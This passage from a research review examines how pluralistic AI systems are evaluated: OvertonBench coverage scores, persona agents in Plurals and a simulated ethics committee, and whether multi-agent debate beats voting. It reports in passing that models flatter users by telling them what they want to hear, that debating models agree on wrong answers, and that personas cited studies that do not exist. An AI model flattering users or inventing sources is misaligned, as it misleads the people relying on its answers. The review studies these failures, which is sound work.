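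Zhong and colleagues don't report a prompted baseline, but VITAL, the source of their other baseline scores, does. EthosAgents scores higher than that prompted baseline with three models (LLaMA2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B) and lower with four. The difference with LLaMA2-7B is 0.2 points. The score for Qwen2.5-14B is also uncertain, because Zhong and colleagues report it as 42.7% in one table and 25.5% in another for what appears to be the same set-up. If the lower figure is right, prompting would do better with five of the seven models. Three of the study's six confidence intervals also don't contain their own scores, so small differences in these results mean little.

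The remaining gains may come partly from the instructions. Each comment is prompted to include two or three core values and specific rights or duties, and Value Kaleidoscope organises the reference lists by values, rights and duties. The baseline prompt doesn't mention these categories. An ablation with Qwen2.5-7B also suggests that the instructions help, since a single persona's comment written to them reached 38.0% coverage, compared with 34.4% for the prompted model. Coverage rose to 43.7% with three personas and 44.3% with six, so adding different roles also helps, up to about the third.

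Zhong and colleagues also reran the original pool on the general situations from *Modular Pluralism*, with LLaMA2-13B as the main model. The pool covered 22.2% of the values, compared with the 29.4% Feng and colleagues had reported, and EthosAgents covered 30.0%. The lower figure for the pool makes the health results less surprising. If 22.2% is right, the pool's fall to 14.8% on health questions is a drop of 7.4 percentage points, about half the 14.6-point drop from the original figure, and the rest is a difference between the two research groups' results with the same method.

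### What a single aligned answer already contains

Lake and colleagues argue that an aligned model gathers many base-model answers into one long response, which may explain why one such model is hard to beat. If so, a pool's comments help only when they contain something the aligned model wouldn't have written. Six lightly trained copies of an aligned assistant may not add much that is new.

The VITAL results fit this account. The plain aligned model covered more values than its base version in all eight pairs, averaging 26.1% compared with 17.2%. But base models are also worse at sticking to a question, so some of their answers may have covered few values because they were off topic.

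The original evidence is coarse because a response gets the label "both" whether it gives one argument on each side or ten different positions. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) call the yes-or-no format unrealistic for this reason in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, and instead ask people whether an answer represents them.

### Coverage judged by the people who hold the views

The OvertonBench test used 1,208 participants who matched the United States population in age, gender, ethnicity and party. It has 60 questions, 15 on political disputes such as gun control and 45 on broader matters such as religion, work and family. Each participant answered three questions. For each one, they wrote a short statement of their own view, then read answers from eight language models and rated, from 1 to 5, how well each answer represented that view. Finally, they marked whether they agreed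 with at least ten statements by other participants.

These votes determine what counts as a viewpoint. An algorithm groups participants who agree and disagree with the same statements, and chooses the number of groups separately for each question. An answer covers a viewpoint if the people in that group give it an average rating of at least 4, which means "mostly represented". The score for a question is then

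coverage = (groups with an average rating of 4 or more) / (all groups)

and a model's OvertonScore is its average over the questions. On gun control the algorithm found six groups. An answer that satisfied only the supporters of stricter laws, about 61% of participants, and a small group with a mixed position, about 5%, would score 2/6, or 0.33. A weighted version counts people instead of groups and would give the same answer 0.66.

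Adjusted for question difficulty, the eight models' scores ranged from 0.350 (Gemma 3-27B) to 0.417 (DeepSeek V3) and averaged 0.39. All eight scored higher than the 0.169 that an answer would get by satisfying only one group per question. In the weighted results, however, only DeepSeek V3, at 0.530, scored higher than the 0.524 that an answer would get by satisfying only the largest group each time.

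The rankings also changed with the topic. OpenAI's o4-mini scored highest on the political questions (0.358) but below average on the others, while DeepSeek V3 scored lowest on the political questions (0.219) and highest on the others (0.492). We should therefore not expect a pool's result on one set of questions to hold for another. VITAL supports the same conclusion.

These ratings catch some failures that an entailment check misses. Suppose an answer on gun control has one sentence saying that some people worry about gun owners' rights, followed by five on the case for stricter laws. A classifier would probably mark the right to bear arms as present, but a gun owner might well give the answer a 2 because it doesn't explain why anyone holds that view. The viewpoints also come from the participants rather than a list generated by GPT-4, and extra sentences raise the score only if readers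 feel better represented by them.

The human ratings are also limited by small groups. Each question had about 60 participants, divided on average into seven groups for the broader questions and nearly ten for the political ones. The mixed position on gun control, at 5%, would be about three people, so whether an answer covers a minority view can depend on how two or three participants felt about it. All the participants live in the United States, so evaluating a pool built to represent other countries would require a new study.

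*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) breaks real crowd responses into separate claims and checks how many of them a model's answer includes. It found that coverage falls when users reveal their own beliefs, because the model tells them what they want to hear. VITAL and OvertonBench both use questions that don't reveal the user's belief, so a prompted model may cover less in ordinary use than in these tests. A pool might resist this better if its community models saw only the question and not the user's opinion, but the aggregator would still see that opinion.

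Readers don't always want high coverage. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) points out that adding perspectives to an answer always improves its OvertonScore, but it also makes the answer longer and harder to read, and can make another group approve of it less. OvertonBench contains a hint of this. Among the seven models that also appear in an earlier study of political slant, those with higher coverage tended to seem more slanted to readers (a correlation of −0.41), though seven models are too few to establish a trend.

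### Can a model replace the human raters?

A study with 1,208 people is too expensive to repeat for every new system, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict the ratings. They gave it each participant's written statement and ratings of other models' answers to the same question. They tested this only on the 15 political questions. The predictions were off by an average of 0.66 points on the five-point scale. Averaging a participant's other seven ratings was nearly as accurate, with an error of 0.70.

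Poole-Dayan and colleagues report a correlation of 0.88 between the automated scores' ranking of models and the human ranking. They calculated this by replacing the human ratings of one model at a time with predictions, keeping the human ratings of the other seven, and averaging the eight resulting correlations. Each comparison therefore uses the same human ratings on both sides for seven of the eight models, which raises the correlation. When all eight models are ranked by their predicted scores, the correlation with the human ranking is only about 0.26. Much of the disagreement comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ranks first by prediction and seventh by human ratings.

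The automated version may therefore help a developer compare drafts of one system, but it is weak evidence that one system covers more viewpoints than another. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* recommends checking automated judges against people for this reason, especially on perspectives unfamiliar to the judge. A pool built from unfamiliar communities would be hard for such a judge to assess.

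### The missing test of a pool

In OvertonBench, Poole-Dayan and colleagues approximated a pool with a calculation that counted a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models' answers satisfied the group that held it. The pooled score was 0.687, compared with 0.417 for the best single model. Different models evidently satisfy different groups, which is an encouraging sign for combining them.

But this number describes eight separate answers rather than one merged answer. An aggregator would have to keep what each group liked about its preferred answer without making the merged answer worse for the others, and in VITAL, aggregators lost roughly half to two-thirds of what the comments had covered. Chance also inflates the number, because when a group has only a few members, the best of eight average ratings will sometimes reach 4 by luck. None of the eight models was a community model, so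 the result shows a possible benefit of variety among general assistants but doesn't show whether community training would add to it.

No published study appears to have tested an actual pool on OvertonBench, or a pool with a 2026 frontier model as the aggregator, though work this recent is easy to miss. Poole-Dayan and colleagues extended their benchmark to GPT-5.1, Grok-4 and Gemini 3 Pro, but they tested these only as single models and used only automated ratings. The direct comparisons of pools with prompting all use main models from 2024 or earlier. A stronger aggregator might lose less of what the comments contain, but it would probably also cover more viewpoints when it answers alone.

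## How do models with assigned viewpoints discuss a question?

Models in a multi-agent debate see one another's comments, unlike the community models in a pool. The range of views in the result therefore also depends on which models read each other's comments and on the prompts' instructions for handling disagreement.

### A loop built to correct errors

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic procedure. Several copies of one language model first answer a question independently. A program then pastes the other copies' answers into each copy's prompt and asks for an updated answer. The copies usually agree after one or more of these exchanges, and their shared answer is the final one.

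One example is a maths problem about a treasure chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy of the model answered 225 gems and another gave the correct answer, 595. After receiving the other copy's working, the first copy changed its answer to 560, then to 595 after another exchange. Two rounds of debate among three copies of gpt-3.5-turbo raised accuracy on 100 grade-school maths problems from 77% to 85%, though a simple majority vote among the copies reached 81%.

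This procedure treats disagreement as a sign of error. When the copies wrote biographies of computer scientists, they tended to disagree about facts the model was uncertain about, and they left those facts out of the final version. Omitting every disputed point is sensible when the dispute is about where someone worked, but it would leave almost nothing in an answer about immigration.

Even on factual questions, the copies sometimes agreed on a wrong answer and confidently affirmed it. Du and colleagues describe the models as "agreeable", perhaps because of preference training. Copies whose prompt presented the other answers as "additional advice" took longer to agree than copies told to base their updated answer on them, but they gave better final answers.

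They also tried an early form of persona agent by telling the copies to behave like a professor, a doctor and a mathematician. Accuracy on 100 exam questions rose from 71.1% to 74.2%, which is within the margin of error. These roles differ in expertise, and each question had one correct answer. In a debate about values, agents need different commitments and a reason not to give them up as soon as they read an objection.

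### Turning a survey respondent into a persona

Plurals, by Ashkinaze and colleagues, is a Python library for setting up such discussions. Each agent is a language model with a task and a profile. The user can leave the profile blank, write one by hand ("a graphic designer"), or have the program draw one from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running survey of American voters' backgrounds and opinions.

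To draw a persona, the user sets a condition, such as being a Californian under 40. The program finds everyone in the February 2024 ANES pilot survey who meets it and picks one person at random, using the survey's weights, so a respondent with a weight of 2 is twice as likely to be picked as one with a weight of 1. It then turns that person's demographic details and political positions into a description that begins "You are a", and adds a template of instructions for playing the part. While developing the system, Ashkinaze and colleagues noticed that models kept to their personas better when the instructions told them not to be overly polite.

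If a user draws twenty personas without setting any conditions, the personas will resemble a small random sample of the people ANES represents. ANES excludes non-citizens, so a simulated assembly on immigration would include none, although immigration policy affects them most.

The first of the six case studies tested whether the extra detail makes the agents' texts more varied. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet wrote 100-word statements on four political issues, 30 for each combination of issue, ideology and type of persona. Some prompts contained only "You are a liberal" or "You are a conservative", while others used liberal or conservative ANES respondents. The ANES personas produced more varied wording in 76 of 80 comparisons with GPT-4o and in all 80 with Claude. Ashkinaze and colleagues call this "almost true by definition", because thirty different prompts should give more varied text than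 one prompt repeated thirty times. The measures count distinct words and phrases, so two agents with the same opinion can score as diverse if one mentions Ohio and the other Texas.

Evidence is mixed on whether the personas hold the same opinions as the people they represent. Ashkinaze and colleagues cite earlier research in which personas built this way answered much like the ANES respondents. In a newer and less encouraging test, *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) asked 640 Korean personas eight policy questions from national surveys. Without a persona, GPT-6-sol's answers were on average 41 percentage points away from the public's. Adding four demographic facts reduced the gap to 30 points, and a full life story left it at 31. The other five models did about as badly with full personas, so a more detailed description is probably not enough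 to make the answers match public opinion.

Some recent designs start from a person's opinions instead. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) sorted members of real citizens' assemblies into five clusters per topic by the answers they gave before deliberating, and based personas on those answers. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), the agent first interviews the person it will represent, so that the person's views are recorded before the group discussion can influence them. These methods seem better suited to representing diverse viewpoints, but basing an agent on real answers doesn't guarantee that it will be faithful to them. Jang and colleagues built agents from the records of 498 respondents to a 2017 Korean poll on two nuclear reactors, but the agents failed to reproduce the panel's initial opinions.

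### Who reads whom

In Plurals, a "structure" determines which agents see which responses. Suppose the question is whether the country should admit fewer immigrants, and the agents play a farmer who hires seasonal workers, a tenant in a crowded city and a nurse in a short-staffed hospital. The table shows what each agent has read before it writes, apart from the question and its own instructions.

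| Structure | Farmer | Tenant | Nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel ("ensemble") | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Chain, one pass | Nothing | The farmer's answer | The tenant's answer, and the farmer's if the settings allow |
| Debate, two turns each | Nothing, then the tenant's reply | The farmer's opening, then the farmer's reply | Not in the debate |

The parallel structure resembles the Overton mode of *Modular Pluralism*, but it uses prompts instead of community training. The agents can't influence each other, but they also can't answer each other's arguments.

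In a chain, each agent sees only responses written before its own. The tenant can respond to the farmer's point about labour shortages, but the farmer doesn't see the tenant's point about rents unless the user runs the chain again. The user can shuffle the order on each pass and set how many earlier responses an agent sees. With the shortest memory, the nurse would see only what the tenant wrote about the farmer's argument.

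The debate structure allows exactly two agents, so the nurse has to sit out or replace one of the others. This structure suits a yes-or-no ballot measure better than a question with three or more defensible answers.

The fourth structure is a graph, in which the user draws arrows between agents. An arrow from A to B means that B reads A's response, and the arrows can't form a loop. In one example, agents comment on an email about a workplace incident. A human resources manager, a public relations officer and a new employee all read the response of a woman drawn from ANES before writing their own. This gives her more influence than the others without a numerical community weight, though they may still ignore her response. Because the arrows can't loop back, she can't reply to theirs.

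In all four structures, an agent passes on only the text of its response. The tenant doesn't know that a farmer wrote the first answer unless the farmer mentions it in the answer. This stops agents from deferring to a job title, but it also keeps them from knowing whether a claim about farm labour comes from an agent that is supposed to know about farming.

In Plurals, an aggregator called a moderator can summarise the responses at the end of the discussion. The user can write the moderator's instructions or have it write its own. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, a model called the Policy Writer instead produces a draft after every round and revises it in light of the next round's arguments, so the agents can object to the wording before it is final.

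Plurals' moderators can also refuse a task, which the sixth case study tested. GPT-4o moderators told to prevent either environmental or physical harm made 360 decisions on six requests, and 91% were correct. The environmental moderator made no mistakes, but the physical-harm moderator accepted the request in 28 of the 90 decisions where it should have refused. Each moderator decided alone, so the study didn't test discussion between models.

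### Consensus or a clearer disagreement

Agents that read other responses also need rules for using them, which Plurals calls combination instructions. Two of its ready-made sets come from political theory. An early generation of deliberative theorists, such as Jürgen Habermas, emphasised giving reasons and reaching consensus. A later generation also valued testimony, storytelling and emotion. They accepted that people may still disagree after a perfect discussion, and thought the discussion worthwhile if it helped people understand their disagreement better.

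Ashkinaze and colleagues started from a published list of nine ideals and turned four of them into two sets of instructions, one for each generation. In both sets, they tell agents to respect each other's viewpoints and to aim at the common good. In the early set, they also tell agents to prefer rational arguments to emotional ones and to argue toward a consensus. In the later set, they ask agents to empathize and to value personal stories, and they permit self-interest within the limits of fairness. The later set's stated goal is "clarifying conflict, not necessarily resolving it". They left out equality because the structures can deliberately give some voices more influence, and accountability because the agents don't make decisions.

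Under the later set, the tenant could tell a story about losing a flat to a higher bidder, and the discussion could end with the tenant and the farmer still opposed. Under the early set, the tenant would have to turn the story into a general argument about rents, and both agents would look for a position they could share. The later set fits Overton pluralism better, because agents following the early set would try to remove the differences that an Overton answer should show. One prompt in *The Deliberative Deficit* combines the aims of the two sets by telling agents to develop a shared understanding without seeking "premature consensus" or averaging their positions.

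Models don't necessarily follow instructions about how to debate, so the second case study tested one such instruction. Pairs of agents debated 30 American ballot measures under two conditions that differed in a single line, which favoured rational arguments in one and emotional communication in the other. Twenty people each saw ten pairs of final responses and picked the response in each pair that better followed a given instruction. They were right 89% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The models can evidently change their style of argument on request. The experiment didn't test whether agents told to clarify a conflict end up with positions further apart than agents told to resolve it, which matters more for showing a range of views.

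### Simulated focus groups against a single prompt

The other three case studies are experiments on real audiences. In each, a single prompt and a simulated focus group produced short texts meant to appeal to conservatives or liberals. Members of that audience then saw the texts in pairs, unlabeled and in random order, and chose one from each pair.

| Text | Model | Participants | Choices | Focus group's text preferred |
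|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar-panel product | GPT-4o | 20 conservatives | 300 | 88% |
| Charter school | Claude Sonnet | 20 liberal parents | 300 | 69% |
| Homeless shelter | Claude Sonnet | 20 liberals | 200 | 66% |

Over all 800 choices, participants preferred the focus group's text 75% of the time.

For the solar panels, ten conservative ANES personas each said in 20 words what product details would appeal to them personally. A moderator turned the replies into a 50-word pitch. The single prompt asked directly for a product that would resonate with conservatives. In earlier trials, similar prompts had produced ideological pitches, such as one about a company founded by a veteran, whereas the personas mostly asked for practical features. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspected that the personas would raise concerns that matter to actual conservatives, such as rural weather.

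The charter-school and shelter experiments arranged the models in a graph. A model without a persona wrote a first draft, three models with liberal personas criticised it separately, and another model without a persona wrote the final text. The published code has no link from the first draft to the final writer, so the final writer seems to have read only the criticisms. The single-prompt text in these experiments came from a stronger baseline that asked the model to reason before writing.

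No persona read another's reply in any of the three experiments. The experiments therefore test whether consulting several personas helps, but they can't show that discussion among the personas adds anything.

It is also unclear how much the personas contributed, because the baselines did not include a single model that first listed the practical features a buyer would want, or one that criticised and rewrote its own draft. The 300 choices about solar panels cover only 15 pairs of texts, all judged by the same 20 people. Ashkinaze and colleagues' regressions account for differences between participants but not between pairs, so one unusually good pitch could influence 20 choices.

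Still, the participants were real members of the audience, and a preference of 88% is large. But they were choosing a product, a school or a proposal, and people can like a text that leaves out most of what their group thinks. Suppose seven of the ten simulated conservatives want lower bills, two want independence from the grid, and one objects to panels on farmland. A pitch about lower bills could win nearly every comparison without mentioning the other two concerns. Unlike the participants in OvertonBench, these participants weren't asked how well a text represented their own view.

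Each experiment also consulted one political side, and only that side judged the result. We don't know what conservatives, or homeless people, would have thought of the shelter proposal. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that a system for writing text that appeals to an audience can also be used to manipulate that audience, and that beating these baselines doesn't make the system helpful in general.

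### A panel of ethicists

*Simulating Ethics* (Zohny, 2025) uses persona agents to examine a disagreement rather than to produce one appealing text. Its system, ADEPT, simulates an ethics committee. Each persona has a plain-text file, which anyone can edit, listing its moral commitments, the questions it tends to ask and a reading list. The personas make opening statements, rebut one another and then vote by secret ballot. ADEPT records every prompt, reply and vote, so a reader can see which arguments lost as well as which policy won.

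The test case was a ventilator shortage during the COVID-19 pandemic, with four policies to choose from. Doctors could give ventilators to the patients most likely to survive, reassess every 48 hours, and move a ventilator if its patient's outlook worsened. They could rank patients by prognosis and settle ties with a lottery that slightly favoured health workers and patients from deprived areas. They could allocate each ventilator once and withdraw it only if treatment became futile. Or they could reassess as in the first policy but give extra points to essential workers.

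Zohny ran the case with two panels of six personas, using OpenAI's o3 model. Both panels included a consequentialist, an intensive-care nurse, a disability-rights advocate and a virtue ethicist. One panel also included a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist, while the other included a Kantian and a legal adviser.

Both panels chose the lottery by four votes to two, but with different majorities. On the panel with the Catholic bioethicist, the nurse and the consequentialist voted for regular reassessment because it would save more lives. On the panel with the legal adviser, they voted for the lottery after the adviser argued that taking a ventilator from one patient for another could break British law and the European Convention on Human Rights. The virtue ethicist switched from the lottery to a single allocation without withdrawal, which the Kantian also supported. According to the paper's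 abstract, all four continuing personas changed position, but the vote tables show a change for only three.

The votes and transcript show a hospital committee that the lottery won twice for different reasons, and that two members rejected it each time. A pool's merged paragraph would probably have hidden most of this.

Why the votes changed is less certain. Zohny ran each panel once and replaced two members at the same time, so the legal adviser's effect is hard to separate from the Kantian's or from random variation between runs. Jang and colleagues found that asking agents the same question again changed 16% of GPT-6-sol's answers. In their simulated discussions, groups ended up with much the same split of opinion when the agents couldn't see one another's contributions. Running each ventilator panel twenty times, and replacing one member at a time, would show whether the nurse reliably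 changes sides when the legal adviser is present.

In *Press Replay on Ethics*, a shorter account from the Uehiro Oxford Institute, Zohny adds that the personas sometimes cited studies that don't exist and got figures wrong. He suggests that experts review the persona files, but this wouldn't catch a false claim made during the debate. If the legal adviser had misstated the law, the nurse and the consequentialist might still have changed their votes, since neither could look it up.

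## Does discussion beat independent answers?

A discussion takes more work than asking the same models separately, so it needs to produce something that separate answers don't. Researchers have mostly tested discussion on questions with a correct answer, because accuracy is easy to measure. On those questions, discussion usually beats a single answer from one model, but it often fails to beat a vote among several independent answers.

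### Etiquette in 75 countries

In one of these experiments, reported in *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment*, Ki, Rudinger and colleagues (2025) took seven open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each, whose training data covered different languages. They had all 21 possible pairs discuss stories from the NormAd-ETI benchmark, which has about 2,600 stories set in 75 countries. Each story describes someone's behaviour in a social situation, and the models have to decide whether it fits the country's etiquette, answering yes, no or neither.

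Each model first answers alone, then writes feedback on the other's answer. Both read the feedback and give a final answer. If the two final answers match, that is the pair's answer, even if it is wrong. If they differ, a larger model, Gemma-2 with 27 billion parameters, reads the exchange and decides.

In 20 of the 21 pairs, the final answer was more accurate than either member alone. Average accuracy was 76.3%, compared with about 67% for a single small model. The exception was the pair of Yi-1.5 and Aya-23, which reached 69.9%, while Yi-1.5 alone scored 70.7%. Yi-1.5's own accuracy fell to 54.8% after it received Aya-23's feedback.

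Ki and colleagues also calculated how much a pair could gain in principle. They counted a story as correct if at least one of the two models had answered it correctly, which is equivalent to using the correct label to choose between their answers. On average, this raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points to 81.9%, a relative gain of 22.5%. They conclude that the models' knowledge is complementary, but a second attempt raises this score even when it adds no new knowledge. If two models were each right 67% of the time and their errors were unrelated, at least one would be right 89% of the time. Most of the real pairs scored lower than that, which suggests that their errors overlapped, but three pairs that included the model EXAONE-3 reached about 91%.

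### The judge alone does about as well

The 27-billion-parameter judge scored 79.2% when it answered the questions alone. Only two of the 21 debating pairs did better, both at 79.7%, and the average pair scored almost three points lower than the judge. An operator who can run the judge would therefore usually get better results by having it answer alone.

Ki and colleagues reply that the debaters themselves improved. By their count, both models became more accurate in 19 of the 21 pairs, with an average relative gain of 7%. They argue that the procedure's gains don't come simply from the judge's ability, because the judge's decisions raised the final accuracy above that of both debaters in only 11 pairs. Averages calculated from their results show what each step contributed.

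| Stage | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Small model alone | 66.9% |
| Small model after reviewing its own answer | 68.9% |
| Small model after exchanging feedback | 71.7% |
| Pair's final answer, with the judge settling disagreements | 76.3% |
| Judge alone | 79.2% |
| Judge after reviewing its own answer | 80.1% |

The reply is partly right. The small models gained almost five points before the judge stepped in, and the judge added almost five more. But the small models also gained two points just from reviewing their own answers without a partner.

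Ki and colleagues also report that the share of stories on which both debaters were right rose from 29.5% to 63.7% during the debate. The starting figure is surprisingly low, because if each model alone is right 66.9% of the time, and at least one of the two is right 81.9% of the time, both must be right on about 52% of stories. Some of the improvement may therefore be recovery from unusually poor opening answers. The main comparisons don't include a test in which the same judge decides from the pairs' first answers without any debate, which would have been useful.

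### Parity between cultural groups

Models tend to be most accurate on English-speaking countries, so Ki and colleagues also checked whether debate narrowed the gap for other countries. They sorted the countries into eight cultural groups and divided accuracy on each group by accuracy on the English-speaking one. A ratio of 1 means the model was equally accurate on both groups.

The average ratio was 0.960 for single small models, 0.969 after they reviewed their own answers, 0.972 after debate and 0.964 for the judge alone. The judge did relatively badly on Orthodox Europe (0.928) and on West and South Asia (0.945), where debate reached 0.950 and 0.998, but it did better than debate on Latin America (0.984 against 0.970). These differences are small, and averaging the debate figures over 21 pairs partly cancels out the peculiarities of individual models. The pair of Gemma-2 and Aya-23 reached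 0.994, but the best of 21 pairs is more likely to have a high score than a single model is.

Stating the relevant norm in the prompt is simpler than discussion and improved both accuracy and parity much more. All the results above used prompts that included this short statement, called a "rule of thumb". Without it, the small models averaged 48.6% accuracy and a parity ratio of 0.905.

The experiment measures whether models know and can apply a country's norms, which is useful for steerable pluralism, but not whether debate brings out the range of views within a country. Each story has only one correct label, which a model can find by applying the country's rule of thumb. Suppose the rule is that guests bring a small gift, and a guest in the story arrives with nothing. The correct label is "no". Even if 30% of the country's people considered the custom old-fashioned, a model would gain nothing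 by mentioning them.

### Why discussion may leave the average belief unchanged

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, offer a mathematical reason to expect little from discussion. In their model, an agent's belief is like a bag of counters, with one colour for each possible answer. The agent answers by drawing a counter at random, so an agent with three counters for the right answer and two for a wrong one is right 60% of the time. In each round, every agent reads all the answers, including its own, and adds a counter of the matching colour to its bag for each one.

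Take five agents that all start with this bag. On average, three of them give the right answer and two the wrong one. Each agent then adds three right counters and two wrong ones, so it has six right counters out of ten, which is still 60%. In general, if an agent has S counters and a belief p in the right answer, and it reads n answers from agents with the same belief,

expected new belief = (S × p + n × p) / (S + n) = p

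A single debate can still change the agents' beliefs substantially. If all five happen to be right in the first round, each agent's belief rises to 80%, and if only one is right, it falls to 40%. Over many debates these changes cancel out. This makes the process a martingale, meaning that the expected next value always equals the present one.

A majority vote does better than a single agent because the agents' errors are independent. If five independent agents are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 68% of the time, and a majority of 21 is right about 83% of the time. With more than two options, voting can help even when each agent is right less than half the time, as long as the right answer is more likely than any other. If a wrong answer is more likely, voting makes things worse. With two options and five agents that are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right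 32% of the time.

Debating before the vote doesn't help in this model. After the first round, all five agents have added the same lucky or unlucky counters, so their errors are no longer independent. In the example, a vote after one round of debate is correct about 67% of the time, slightly less often than a vote on the first answers.

Choi and colleagues compared debate with voting on independent answers, using five agents on seven benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1%, the best form of debate 73.8%, and a vote on the agents' first answers 76.9%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the averages were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%, respectively. With three GPT-4 agents, voting and one round of debate scored within about a percentage point of each other on four tests.

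The agents' average accuracy is reported as essentially flat over the rounds, but this is true of only some tests. With Qwen2.5-7B, it barely changed on sentence completion (79.0% to 78.7%) but fell from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic. The data therefore better support the claim that discussion doesn't reliably raise accuracy than the claim that it leaves accuracy unchanged.

Earlier studies may have found an advantage for debate partly because of how they extracted final answers from the agents' responses. When Choi and colleagues made agents state the final answer in a fixed format, voting scored 94.0% on grade-school maths and debate scored 88.7%. When they used the extraction method from Du and colleagues' original debate study, debate scored higher, with 75.3% to voting's 67.0%.

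### When the assumptions fail

The proof requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads. This holds if all agents start identical and everyone reads everyone. It can fail in a chain, where agents in the middle read more neighbours than those at the ends, or when agents start with different beliefs. With different starting beliefs, the group's combined belief still stays the same in expectation if everyone reads everyone and all agents hold their beliefs equally firmly. If the agents that are right hold their beliefs more firmly than the others, the average agent can become more accurate.

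A more important assumption is that agents only count answers and ignore the reasons for them. If a sound argument is more persuasive than an unsound one, the expected belief in the right answer rises. Choi and colleagues showed how much this could matter by preventing agents from abandoning a correct answer. After five rounds, accuracy on formal logic was 68.3%, compared with 50.0% in an ordinary debate. This intervention requires knowing the correct answer in advance. In a version that doesn't, agents kept any answer that matched the majority's. This also improved on ordinary debate, but was less accurate on average than a simple vote.

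Sound arguments should have the greatest advantage where anyone can check them, as in a logic puzzle. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) used puzzles in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie and spies may do either. Three agents had to work out each character's role from the characters' statements. They first proposed full solutions, then discussed one character at a time and revised their answers. The share of puzzles the group solved completely rose from 17.3% to 69.3% with four characters, and from 3.3% to 36.0% with eight.

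These gains are much larger than in the other studies, but discussion may not be the only cause. The agents made their first proposal all at once, but worked through the puzzle step by step in the debate. None of the six controlled comparisons let a single model work through the characters in the same way. The initial vote was also a weak baseline, solving 17.3% of the four-character puzzles while the average agent solved 35.3%.

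Wu and colleagues also found that agents often followed the majority instead of the argument. Agents that began a round in a correct majority almost always stayed correct. When agents began in an incorrect majority, those running Gemini 2.5 Flash ended the round with the right answer 34.4% of the time, while those running the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so 3.6% of the time in one of the teams. Teams with stronger models did better, and mixing models helped a little if some were strong. A second pass through the puzzle made no significant difference.

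### Comparisons at equal computing budget

Three agents that debate for three rounds write nine answers, so a fair comparison is to sample nine independent answers and take the most common one, a method called self-consistency. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) compared the two methods with 23 open models. Averaged over four tests of maths, knowledge and common sense, a single answer was right 80.4% of the time, debate 84.4% and the nine-answer vote 84.8%. The vote was 2.3 points better than debate on common-sense questions, and the two did not reliably differ on the other three tests. Debate also used several times as many tokens as the vote, since each agent has to read the others' answers.

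In the debate transcripts, agents changed a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 4.0%. The strict version of Choi and colleagues' argument doesn't predict this net gain for individual agents. But an agent can improve just by adopting the majority's answer, which doesn't change the result of the vote.

Using different models didn't give debate an advantage either. Ferreira and colleagues formed 80 teams of three models and compared each team's debate with a vote among nine independent answers from the same models. Debate was about one point worse on average. For the etiquette experiment, this suggests that a vote alone can often provide the benefit of combining models with different knowledge.

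Personas also lowered accuracy. Three nearly identical personas reduced accuracy on common-sense questions by 7.3 points compared with a debate without personas, and more distinct ones reduced it by less. These personas were reasoning styles, such as a Zen master who speaks in koans, and the models were mostly small, so the result is weak evidence about a large model that speaks for a farmer or a tenant.

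Ferreira and colleagues also found a technical fault that can make debate look worse than it is. Long transcripts sometimes filled the space available for the model's input and output, so agents returned empty answers that counted as wrong. Fixing this reduced debate's deficit in one comparison from 1.84 points to 0.06. Other studies of models that write long answers may have had the same problem undetected.

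Some of the 2026 evidence favors discussion. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) compared methods by estimated running time, using Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 difficult multiple-choice questions. With up to about twenty times the computing of a single answer, the best accuracy was 68.7% for voting, 70.0% for debate and 71.4% for mixture-of-agents, in which several copies of the model write drafts, further copies combine them, and a final copy writes the answer. Mixture-of-agents resembles a pool with an aggregator more than a debate, because no copy defends its own draft.

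Each of these scores comes from 1,000 questions, so its standard error is about 1.4 points. Each is also the best result from several settings that Wunderlich and colleagues tried. Debate's 1.3-point lead over voting is therefore weak evidence of a real difference, and the lead of mixture-of-agents is somewhat stronger evidence.

Two other studies from May 2026 found opposite effects of debate. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B scored 66.7% on a hard knowledge test when each copy corrected its own work in isolation, but only 60.7% when the copies debated. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that debate did slightly better than voting on average, with gains on some questions largely offset by losses on others.

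### The value of answering before reading

How a group reaches its decision can matter as much as whether it talks. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared four voting rules with three consensus rules, using three expert personas on Llama 3 8B. Voting was 13.2 points better on reasoning tests, while consensus was 2.8 points better on knowledge tests. Much of the reasoning gap comes from one set of murder mysteries, where voting scored 54.8% and consensus 28.4%. On these mysteries, the 8B model often failed to follow the instructions under the consensus rules. Llama 3 70B didn't have this problem, and the large gap disappeared.

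Their tests of independence are more useful for designing a discussion. On a set of yes-or-no reasoning questions, requiring every agent to write its own draft before reading the others raised accuracy by 3.3 points. Letting agents see one another's solutions from the previous round, but not discuss them, raised it by 7.4 points and also produced more varied answers. Adding agents tended to help, while adding rounds of discussion before the vote tended to reduce accuracy slightly. Wunderlich and colleagues likewise found that adding agents helped more reliably than adding rounds.

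### Questions with no correct answer

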